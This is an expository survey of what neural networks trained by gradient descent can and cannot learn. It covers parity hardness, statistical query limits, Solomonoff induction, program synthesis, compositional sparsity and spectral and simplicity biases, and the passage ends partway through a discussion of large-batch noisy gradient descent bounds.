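# What gradient-trained neural networks can and cannot learn: perception, probabilistic inference and program synthesis

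## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers usually set the weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes them in many small steps, each meant to lower the network's error on a handful of examples. In the 2010s this method produced systems that recognised objects in photographs and words in speech far better than earlier software had. For years it did badly at finding a short computer program from a few examples of what the program should do, although this looks like a much smaller task.

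*TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) compared gradient descent with constraint solvers on the task of finding programs. It introduced a language in which a researcher describes a problem once and then gives the same description to different solvers. Constraint solvers treat each example as a logical condition on the unknown program and look for a program that meets all the conditions. They did much better than gradient descent, although gradient descent was by then successfully setting the millions of weights in image classifiers.

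A network may fail like this because no setting of its weights computes the program, or because gradient descent does not find a setting that does. Even when gradient descent cannot find one, a larger system that contains a trained network may still produce the program by other means. People often confuse these claims when they argue about what neural networks can do.

### Networks, losses and gradients

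A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The last layer gives the answer, and a loss function computes a single number that measures how far that answer is from the correct one.

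The gradient has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step multiplies each entry by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. For example, with a weight of 0.50, an entry of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, takes the step, draws another batch and repeats. It uses only the local slope and never compares distant settings of the weights.

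The target is the rule that the network should learn. It comes from a function class, which is a set of possible input-output rules. One class that recurs in this field is the parities. A parity function computes whether the number of ones in a chosen subset of bits is odd. If the subset is positions 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 has three ones there, so the answer is "odd". Flipping a bit reverses the answer if the bit is in the subset and has no effect otherwise. On 30 bits there are 2³⁰ subsets, so the class has about a billion members.

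### Expressivity, learnability and generalisation

Expressivity is the question of whether some setting of the weights computes the target. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) used a network whose single hidden layer had ten times as many units as input bits, and proved that a network of this size can represent every parity on those bits.

Learnability is whether training finds such a setting with feasible data and computation, and here the same network failed. The experimenters picked a random subset of the bit positions, labelled random strings with the parity of the bits in that subset, and trained the network on them. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the strings grew longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. The difficulty comes from choosing the subset at random. The problem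 is not hard when the designer knows the subset in advance, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point to a recurrent network that handles the parity of all the bits.

The data also contain enough information to determine the answer. Each labelled string gives a linear equation in 30 unknown bits, where each bit records whether one position is in the subset. Slightly more than 30 random strings are normally enough to fix the solution, which a computer can find at once by Gaussian elimination. Gradient descent does not learn it from the data, even though the network can represent it.

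Generalisation concerns inputs that were not in the training data. A lookup table that stores 1,000 labelled 30-bit strings gets all of them right, but they make up only about one in a million of the possible inputs, and the table has no basis for labelling the rest. If the labels come from a parity function, a learner restricted to parities would label every input correctly from the same 1,000 examples. Its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data, suits this target but would be useless for photographs.

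### Programs and their probabilities

Program synthesis means producing an explicit program that meets a specification. Song's lecture slides, *Deep Learning for Program Synthesis*, list natural-language descriptions, input-output examples and translation as ways to specify what the user wants. Examples alone rarely determine a single program. If the only example is that 2 should yield 4, the program might double, square or add two. Adding the example that 3 should yield 9 rules out doubling and adding two, but squaring and infinitely many stranger programs still fit both examples.

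Bayes' rule gives a principled way to weigh the candidates:

P(program | data) = P(data | program) × P(program) / P(data)

P(program) is the prior, the probability of the program before anyone has seen data. P(data | program) is the likelihood, the probability that the program would have produced these data. The left-hand side, taken over all candidates, is the posterior over programs. A popular prior favours short programs and halves the weight for every extra bit of length. Suppose the data are the symbols 01010101 and there are only three candidates, with lengths invented for the illustration:

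| Program | Length in bits | Prior weight | Likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat 01 for ever | 10 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 88% |
| Toss a fair coin for each symbol | 5 | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁸ | 11% |
| Print 01010101, then only ones | 16 | 2⁻¹⁶ | 1 | 1% |

The coin program is the shortest, but it fits the data poorly. To predict the next symbol, a Bayesian averages the candidates' predictions, weighting each by its candidate's posterior probability. Here, the probability that the next symbol is 0 comes to about 93%.

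The coin program is a very small probabilistic program. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) adopts an existing definition of probabilistic programs as ordinary programs that can also draw values at random and condition on observations. One of its examples picks a random string of characters and draws it as a distorted Captcha image. Conditioning the program on a particular image yields a posterior over the strings that could have produced it. For one badly smudged image, the posterior was split between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY". The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator, P(data), is a sum over every possible string, and the number of strings grows exponentially with length. Amortised inference avoids repeating that work for each new image by training a network on many simulated problems, after which the network outputs an approximate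 posterior in one pass.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed to do the weighing over all programs at once. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives his prior for a binary string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits on some fixed universal machine, that is, a computer that can run any program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). The guarantee attached to this predictor is remarkable. If some computable process generates the data, then the predictor's expected squared errors, added up over an unlimited run of predictions, stay below a constant times the length of the shortest program for that process.

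No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by writing down, at each point, a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on it. Hence no computable method succeeds on all computable sequences.

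The ideal also depends on the choice of machine, since a program that is long in one language may be short in another. Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), considers the usual replies that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate and that each prior has computable approximations. These replies can't be relied on together, because two computable approximations need not converge with each other.

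This matters for the claim that large networks work because they approximate Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) pursued one version of this idea as an engineering project, training networks on the outputs of universal machines so that the networks would amortise Solomonoff's calculation. They observe that networks can in theory carry out any computation but that training by SGD can limit this in practice, which is another example of the gap between expressivity and learnability. The claim is weak as a general explanation, though, because, as Sterkenburg points out, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of universal machine and resource limit. A learner succeeds because its particular inductive bias fits the data. Solomonoff induction is much more useful for defining the best conceivable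 answer than for explaining how a network arrives at one.

### Four ways in which training and programs meet

The weights can themselves act as the program. A network trained on worked sums that can add new numbers carries out some procedure, but no one can print that procedure as source code. Andrej Karpathy called this "Software 2.0" in a 2017 essay, which Murfet (2018) quotes at length in *Spaces of programs and synthesis*. Researchers at the time also attached memory and other computer-like parts to networks, as in the Neural Turing Machine. Gaunt and colleagues note that the program in such models is still inside the network, where one can study it only by observing what it does on particular inputs.

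Gradient descent can instead search for explicit source code, using a differentiable interpreter. Gaunt and colleagues illustrate this with a tape of zeros and ones, where a four-entry table determines each new cell from the two before it. The table's four bits are the source code, so there are 16 possible programs. Gradient descent cannot change a bit gradually, so the method replaces each bit with a probability, say 0.6 that the entry is 1. The interpreter computes with these probabilities and outputs a probability for the last cell. The loss compares that with the observed value, and gradient steps shift the four probabilities. If they end near 0 or 1, rounding them gives a readable program. An old worry about this approach is that small changes to a program need not have small effects. Edsger Dijkstra wrote that changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. François Chollet argued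 in 2017 that gradient training could not be enough on its own for program-like models, but Murfet disagrees.

A trained network can also write code. SGD first trains the network on a large body of text and programs. Someone then describes a task, the network outputs source code as text, and an ordinary computer runs it. Today's code-writing language models work this way.

Finally, a trained network can propose programs while a search tests them. Song lists DeepCoder and RobustFill, both from 2017, among the systems that learned from large synthetic datasets to guide a search over possible programs. The search runs candidates on the given examples and discards those that fail. Most of the network's proposals can be wrong, as long as the search finds a correct program before it runs out of time or compute.

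A limit on one of these arrangements may not apply to another, as the random parity on 30 bits illustrates. Training a network directly on labelled strings fails. A differentiable interpreter whose unknown source code is the subset should also fail if it learns only from the gradient on the same strings, since the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues covers any differentiable predictor. But a network that writes code only has to write the elimination routine, a textbook exercise, and that routine finds the subset without gradient descent. A proposer with a tester could even try all of the subsets, about a billion, though at 100 bits this would be hopeless without good proposals.

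Other limits apply only to the differentiable interpreter. Gaunt and colleagues found that gradient descent worked best when the program representation had more parameters than it needed, so a failure with a compact representation is poor evidence about a large network. Song reports a case where changing the arrangement removed the limit. Networks trained end to end to parse expressions scored 0% on inputs longer than those in training, while a network that learned to operate a hand-designed parsing machine scored 100% on inputs 500 times longer. However, the machine's design restricted what the network could learn.

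### What the evidence can show

A theorem covers every case that meets its conditions, including networks nobody has built, but the result can depend heavily on those conditions. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD on a network of moderate size can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. Their proof uses one example per step and a specially constructed starting point, from which training in effect emulates the other algorithm. They also proved that gradient descent with large batches and a modest amount of noise cannot learn random parities efficiently from any starting point. The claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity is therefore false unless it specifies the noise and batch size. A theorem also cannot establish whether the tasks people care about resemble random parities.

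Small experiments are useful because the researcher knows the target exactly and can vary one thing at a time. A success shows that the target can be learned. A failure is harder to interpret, because another step size or a longer run might have worked. On one problem where plain gradient descent got stuck, Gaunt and colleagues found that adding noise to the gradients let it solve small instances, but no setting they tried worked on the largest.

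Benchmarks measure average performance on a sample of tasks, which can hide large errors on individual tasks. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyzes a predictor that falls short of the Bayesian ideal by a small amount η, measured in bits of extra loss over the whole mixture of environments. Its additional squared error is at most of order η when averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weight, but can be of order η/w in a single environment of weight w. If η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, η/w is 10,000. Real networks need not come near this worst case, but a good average does not rule it out. Song describes hidden errors in a model that synthesizes programs in Karel, a simple language for steering a robot around a grid. Changing the distribution of test examples cut the model's accuracy to as little as 0.04%. Retraining on more evenly spread examples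 recovered much of the loss, so the original score had partly measured the match between training and test data.

Observed use shows whether a whole system is worth having. FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that infers a text transformation from examples the user types, is the best-known early product of program synthesis. Its adoption shows that people have tasks of this kind and that the tool handles enough of them to be useful. But users choose which tasks to give it and correct its output, so adoption is weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks nobody tried. Use is even weaker evidence of which part of a system produced the result. When a product combines a trained network with search, tests and a human reviewer, its success alone cannot show what the network learned through gradient descent.

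## Why neural networks learn perceptual functions well

In image and speech recognition, a single trained network performs most of the task without a program search or an interpreter around it, so its success is fairly direct evidence of what gradient descent can learn. People often explain that success by the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function of d numbers on a bounded region and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer and enough units computes the function to within ε everywhere in the region. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) gives the condition that the units' activation function must be continuous and not a polynomial, which the ReLU satisfies.

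The universal approximation theorem explains little about why neural networks learn perceptual functions well. Polynomials can also approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, yet fitting polynomials to pixels is a poor way to recognise faces. The theorem doesn't bound the number of units a network may need, and it doesn't address training. It even covers parity, since a continuous function can pass through any finite set of labelled points.

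### The curse of dimensionality

The number of units needed depends on how freely the function can vary. Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube of side 1 and the function has smoothness r, meaning that it has r bounded derivatives. If we divide the cube into cells of side h, a suitable polynomial matches the function in each cell to within about h^r, so an error of ε requires cells of side about ε^(1/r). The cube contains (1/h)^d cells, or about ε^(−d/r), and each cell needs its own parameters.

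Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved that no method can do much better if its parameters change continuously as the target function changes. Any such method that handles every function of smoothness r needs n ≥ c·ε^(−d/r) parameters, where c is a constant. For ε = 0.1 and r = 2, ten inputs require 0.1^(−5), or 100,000, parameters, up to the constant. A thousand inputs, roughly the number of pixels in a 32 × 32 grey image, require 10⁵⁰⁰. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the curse of dimensionality.

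The number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary continuous function also grows exponentially with the dimension d of the data. As Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, the distance from one example to its nearest neighbour shrinks only as P^(−1/d) as the number of examples P grows. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about 10 million images. Even if those images vary in only about 50 dimensions, learning an arbitrary continuous function on them would take more than 10²⁰ examples. Networks still learn to classify them, so the functions they learn must be far from arbitrary.

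### Functions made of small parts

Poggio and colleagues trace the success to composition. Their basic example is a function of eight inputs, built as a tree of seven smaller functions that each take two inputs. Four of these combine the original inputs in adjacent pairs, two combine the results, and the last produces the output. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) defines a function as compositionally sparse if parts that each depend on just a few variables can compute it, and the number of parts grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, d.

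A deep network can give each part its own small group of units. Repeating the earlier count with two inputs puts the cost of one part at about ε^(−2/r). A binary tree over d inputs has d − 1 parts, so the total is about (d − 1)·ε^(−2/r). Errors in the lower parts don't explode on the way up, because each smooth part has a limited slope. For ε = 0.1 and r = 2, leaving out the constants, the counts are:

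| Inputs | Any function of smoothness 2 | Tree of two-input parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100,000 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 9,990 |

The network does not have to match the tree exactly, as long as its wiring contains the tree.

The figure of 10⁵⁰⁰ is for handling every smooth function. Compositional functions are a small subset of these, so the argument so far doesn't prove that a shallow network must fail on them. Depth separation results supply such a proof for particular functions, which a deep network can compute with few units and a shallow one cannot. Matus Telgarsky's proof uses a sawtooth. Two ReLU units can make a tent, a line that climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding one tent into another doubles the number of straight pieces, so twenty layers with 40 units in all make 2²⁰ pieces, about a million. A single hidden layer of N ReLU units, applied to one input, makes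 at most N + 1 pieces, so it needs about a million units for the same curve. Poggio and colleagues also cite Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, who found functions for which the gap in size between shallow and deep networks grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, have a tree-like structure built in. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network normally uses the same weights at every position. Poggio and colleagues trained five-layer convolutional networks with and without this weight sharing on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both versions clearly beat fully connected networks of two and five layers. Most of the advantage therefore came from stacking local patches, as the theory predicts, although this was one comparison on one dataset.

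### A model of hierarchical data

Perceptual data plausibly have this structure because of how the world produces them. Objects have parts, and the parts have edges and textures. Spoken sentences consist of words, which consist of syllables and shorter sounds. In trained vision networks, units near the input respond to edges, and deeper units respond to things like faces. To measure how much this structure helps learning, Cagnetta and colleagues built the random hierarchy model, which generates artificial data whose hierarchy is known exactly.

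In the model, each class has m spellings, and each spelling is a string of s high-level features. Each of those features has m spellings of its own, each a string of s lower-level features, and so on down L levels, so an input has d = s^L bottom-level features. The spelling rules are drawn at random and then kept fixed. The network receives only the bottom-level features and the class.

They trained networks by SGD and counted the examples needed. For two-layer networks, tested on inputs with only four features, the count grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs, which is exponential in d. Deep networks needed about C·m^L examples, where C is the number of classes. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, that is about 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible inputs.

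The formula follows from a counting argument. Because the rules are random, a short group of neighbouring features at the lowest level appears somewhat more often in some classes than in others. All spellings of the same higher-level feature share the same pattern of frequencies, so a learner that detects these patterns can replace each group with one symbol, which shortens the input, and then repeat the process. With v symbols per level, the frequencies differ between classes by a relative amount of about √(mv/m^L). Sampling noise with P training examples is about √(Cmv/P), which equals that difference when P = C·m^L, the same number found in the experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network, that a single gradient step is enough to detect these frequencies. In the full networks, hidden layers stopped responding to swaps between spellings at the same number of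 examples.

They then removed the frequency differences, so that every group was equally common in every class. The data still had the tree structure and the network's depth still matched it, but test error stayed close to the level of random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, most clearly when there were more than two symbols. With two classes and two symbols, this task is the parity problem, as Leonardo Petrini also explains in his thesis, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023). A hierarchy is thus not enough for gradient descent; the small pieces must also carry some information about the answer, as a patch of fur does when the task is to tell whether a photograph shows an animal.

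Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula to CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels (L = 3) and m between 5 and 15, it gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak support because the values of m and L are guesses and the range is wide.

Danhofer and colleagues discuss two rival explanations. One is that images lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the number of pixels. The other is that the label depends on only a few directions in input space. Deep networks can learn the random hierarchy model even when it lacks both properties, so neither is necessary. Cagnetta and colleagues add that shallower methods can also exploit both properties, so these would not explain the advantage of depth.

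### The preference for low frequencies

Neural networks have a well-measured inductive bias related to frequency. Frequency here means how fast the output changes as the input changes, not fine detail within a picture.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest, so the order did not depend on which wave contributed most to the error. When the researchers randomly perturbed the trained weights, the fit to the fast waves worsened first. Part of the explanation is that fast oscillation needs steep slopes, which need large weights, and gradient descent enlarges weights only gradually.

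Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for very wide networks in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. The error splits into components, and each shrinks at its own rate. A component with rate λ falls roughly as e^(−λt) over training time t, so one with a rate 100 times smaller takes 100 times as long to shrink by the same factor. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother components are easier to learn.

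This bias gives some protection against noise. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the correct labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A low-frequency wave hurt performance on held-out digits, but a high-frequency wave barely affected the best score reached during training, because the network had fitted the true labels before it began to fit the wave.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) also found spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. A good classifier seems to be nearly flat around each kind of object and to change quickly somewhere in between, so a smoother function is not always better.

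### The preference for simple functions

Researchers can also study this bias before any training, by repeatedly setting a network's weights at random and recording which function it computes. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that simple functions come up far more often than complex ones because a much larger share of the possible weight settings produces them.

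Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how likely a network with random weights is to compute simple and complex functions of seven bits. Seven bits give 128 inputs and hence 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times and wrote each resulting function as a string of 128 output bits. They scored the string's complexity K with a Lempel-Ziv measure, based on the same idea as common file compression. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, which nearly cancels this fall, so the random network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

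Earlier studies could hardly change the strength of this bias, which made it difficult to show that the bias was responsible for good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions in networks with tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped activation function) by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They compared standard deviations of 1 and 8, training each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 inputs, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets.

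The weakly biased network still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was too little to offset the exponential growth in the number of complex functions. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution also worsened results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with training sets of 1,000 and 5,000 images. This is good evidence that the bias toward simple functions matters, but changing the initial weights also alters how signals pass through the layers, which may account for part of the difference.

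A preference for simple functions helps only if the target functions are simple. The "no free lunch" theorems show that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible ways of labelling inputs with two classes. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that almost all of those labellings have no pattern. Fewer than one bit string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself, whereas real datasets compress well.

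To test how general the match is, they rearranged tables of data about topics such as airline delays and clicks into images and trained vision networks on them. Although the tables have no spatial structure, they could still derive useful guarantees of accuracy on new rows. They also found that GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and that language models with random weights also assign these sequences higher probability.

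### Smooth signals and functions that flip with every bit

Photographs and sounds suit these biases. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, changing one pixel almost never turns a cat into a dog, and many separate patches each carry some evidence about the label. The majority function is a very simple model of this redundancy. If the label is the majority of 31 random bits, each bit matches it about 57% of the time, and a few hundred examples are enough to detect this correlation. If the label is instead the parity of those bits, each bit matches it exactly half the time. Changing any one bit also changes the parity, so a smooth guess from a string's nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer.

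Parity also shows that having a short program is not enough to make a function simple in the sense that networks favour. Its program is one line long, about as short as a program can be. But the law that Mingard and colleagues use is only an upper bound on probability, so it makes complex functions rare without making every simple function common. Networks favour particular kinds of simplicity. The sawtooth from the depth separation proof is a similar case, because twenty thin layers can represent it, but it has extremely high frequencies, which gradient descent learns last.

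The same biases can mislead a network on images. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem often uses superficial features that are reliable only in the training context. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them is simple and may do well on held-out photographs from the same source, but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

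### From representation to learning

Danhofer and colleagues proved that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because the calculation can be written as a circuit with a polynomial number of gates, each with only a few inputs. This greatly widens the class of functions that deep networks are known to represent at reasonable size. It also makes compositional sparsity a weaker explanation of why perception in particular is easy to learn, because multiplication, sorting and encryption are compositionally sparse too. So is the parity of d bits, which a tree of d − 1 two-input gates can compute.

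They note that an efficient representation does not guarantee efficient learning, citing a 1986 result of Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as most cryptography assumes, then no efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits from examples.

Danhofer and colleagues leave open whether SGD alone can discover the learnable parts of those functions or whether it needs help, such as convolutional wiring or a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They cite evidence that SGD can work out which inputs matter at the first layer, but recovering a whole tree requires much more. Theorems about sample size are more encouraging. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for compositional targets, the error of a fully connected deep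 network shrinks at a rate that depends on the number of inputs to the largest part, not on the total number of inputs. However, such theorems usually assume that training finds the best-fitting network, which gradient descent may not do.

The random hierarchy experiments are better evidence on this point, since they used SGD itself. Fully connected networks with enough layers learned the task as well, although their wiring did not have the tree built in. But they succeeded only when training changed their internal features. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks in the lazy regime, where weights barely move from their random starting values, again needed exponentially many examples, even when their wiring matched the tree.

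Mingard and colleagues find the same preference for simple functions in the idealised, infinitely wide networks that theorists use to describe lazy training. A bias already present in random weights therefore can't be the whole reason that deep networks learn hierarchical data. They expect feature learning to be an important part of why deep networks beat other methods on large datasets, and they describe the theory of how SGD learns features as still in its early stages.

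## Functions that gradient descent provably fails to learn

Theory explains some failures of gradient descent better than it explains the successes. Most proofs of these failures start from the fact that gradient descent uses its training data mainly through averages. A step on a large batch sums the gradients from thousands of examples, and the contribution of any single example can't be recovered from the total. Gradient descent can solve most learning problems without this detail, but not parity.

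### Learning from averages

*Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defines the statistical query (SQ) model, the standard model of a learner that sees only averages. Instead of seeing individual examples, the learner queries an oracle. Each query specifies a property of labelled examples, such as "the third bit is 1 and the label is odd", and a tolerance τ. The oracle returns the fraction of all examples with that property, with an error of up to τ in whichever direction helps the learner least. For an efficient SQ learner, both the number of queries and 1/τ must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Anyone with real examples can simulate the oracle, because about 1/τ² of them are enough to estimate a fraction to within τ.

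Kearns designed the statistical query (SQ) model to find learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. He proved that any class an SQ learner can learn efficiently can also be learned efficiently from examples when a random fraction of the labels, below one half, is wrong. Almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable from examples was also efficiently learnable from statistical queries. The notable exception was parity, which he proved no SQ learner can learn efficiently.

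Gradient descent nearly fits the statistical query model. Each entry of the gradient is an average, over the data, of a quantity computed from each example separately, so computing the entry amounts to making a statistical query. Rounding and sampling error play the role of the query's tolerance. The fit is imperfect because these errors are not chosen to mislead the learner, and because a gradient computed on a small batch can reveal information about individual examples.

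*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. Let b be the number of examples in a batch and ρ the precision of each gradient entry, on a scale from −1 to 1. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ² for inputs of n bits, SGD with polynomial resources is no more powerful than an SQ learner. If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitably constructed network can imitate any learner that works from examples. With 8 bits of precision, the SQ limit holds for batches well above 65,536 × log n, and the imitation works for batches below 32. With 16 bits, the corresponding figures are about 4.3 billion × log n and 8,192. The SQ theorems therefore don't strictly apply to many ordinary training runs. Ordinary networks still fail on random parities, and the reason can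 be seen in the gradient.

### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of a subset is the product of its bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how much the gradient would change if a different one of the possible targets were the true one.

Let p(x) be the network's output on input x, and let g_j(x) be the rate at which that output changes as weight j changes. With the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient entry for weight j is

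E[(p(x) − h(x)) g_j(x)] = E[p(x) g_j(x)] − E[h(x) g_j(x)],

where E denotes the average over all inputs. The first term on the right does not involve the target. Everything the gradient reveals about h is in the last term, which measures the correlation between h and g_j.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. If we multiply them, each bit they share appears twice and cancels, since (−1)² = 1. The product is therefore the parity of the bits in exactly one of the two subsets. It equals +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. Geometrically, the parities are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in a space of functions.

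A single function such as g_j cannot point strongly in many perpendicular directions at once. By Bessel's inequality, a relative of Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of g_j with all the members of H add up to at most E[g_j(x)²]. The mean squared correlation is therefore at most E[g_j(x)²]/|H|, where |H| is the number of targets. Adding this up over all the weights gives

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/|H|,

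where G² is the sum of E[g_j(x)²] over the weights. The network's architecture enters only through G. A deeper or wider network helps only if it makes G enormous. The same bound holds for common classification losses.

On 30 bits, |H| is about a billion, so the variance is at most about 10⁻⁹ × G², and the gradient for one target typically differs from the average over all targets by at most about G/32,768. Early in training, while the outputs are small, a batch of B random examples estimates the gradient with a squared error of roughly G²/B. The part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore exceeds the sampling noise only when B reaches about a billion, so a single informative step needs about a billion examples. Gaussian elimination has more than a 99.9% chance of finding the subset from 40 random strings. Adding one bit doubles the batch size needed for an informative gradient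 step, while elimination needs only one more example.

The gradient signal is stronger when the class of candidate functions is smaller. If the class contains only parities of exactly three of the 30 positions, it has 4,060 members, and a few thousand examples are enough to detect the signal. This is why experimenters can train small networks on sparse parities, which involve only a few bits.

Bessel's inequality also gives a short proof that SQ learners fail on parities. For any query, at most 1/(4τ²) parities have a true answer that differs by more than τ from the answer for coin-flip labels. The oracle can return the coin-flip answer whenever it is within tolerance, so with τ = 0.001 each such answer rules out at most 250,000 candidates. Identifying one parity on 100 bits would therefore take about 5 × 10²⁴ queries. On 30 bits it would take only about 4,000, so the failure of ordinary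 networks at that size partly reflects the particular averages their gradients compute, which were not chosen to detect parity.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe this difficulty for real-valued inputs, when the target applies a periodic function, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of the inputs with unknown weights. For smoothly distributed inputs, the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs and the length of the weight vector grow. A long weight vector makes the output oscillate quickly, so these targets are an extreme case of the high-frequency functions that networks learn last.

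### A flat surface without false valleys

Gradient descent's failure to learn parity may not be due to poor local minima, a popular explanation for failed training. A poor local minimum is a setting of the weights that is better than its neighbours but worse than the best. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network in which each node combines its inputs by multiplication and addition. These networks can represent every parity at small size, and the SQ limit applies to them for the same reason as to ordinary networks. Furman and colleagues proved that if a tree tensor network can represent the target, each of its local minima with the smallest possible weights is also a global minimum.

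The obstacle is a kind of saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is lower in some direction. For the parity of n inputs, the saddle around a half-learned solution has order at least n/2, so the loss falls no faster than about the (n/2)-th power of the distance from the saddle. With 30 inputs, moving 0.1 away changes the loss by on the order of 10⁻¹⁵. Furman and colleagues conjecture that other hard targets produce similar saddles. They have not extended the result to ReLU networks.

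Networks can represent parity, but gradient descent cannot efficiently learn it. An explanation of why deep learning works therefore can't apply equally well to every target. It has to appeal to some property of the targets that people actually train networks on.

### Large batches and single examples

The variance bound does not by itself prove that training fails, because an exact gradient would still contain the tiny difference between targets. Abbe and Sandon also note that the right algorithm could reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual examples. Their theorem proves that training fails for noisy gradient descent with large batches.

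They add a little random noise to every step and compare training on the true labels with training on coin flips. If the batches are large, the two gradients differ by so little that the noise hides the difference, and the two trained networks end up with almost the same probability distribution. A network trained on coin flips predicts no better than chance, so a network trained on the parity hardly does better. In general they obtain

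accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4),

where m is the batch size, σ is the size of the noise, and J is the total length of the gradient steps in training on coin flips. C is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random, which for parities on n bits is 2⁻ⁿ. When m is huge, the last factor is close to zero and pins accuracy near one half. When m is 1, that factor is at least 1 and the bound no longer excludes success.

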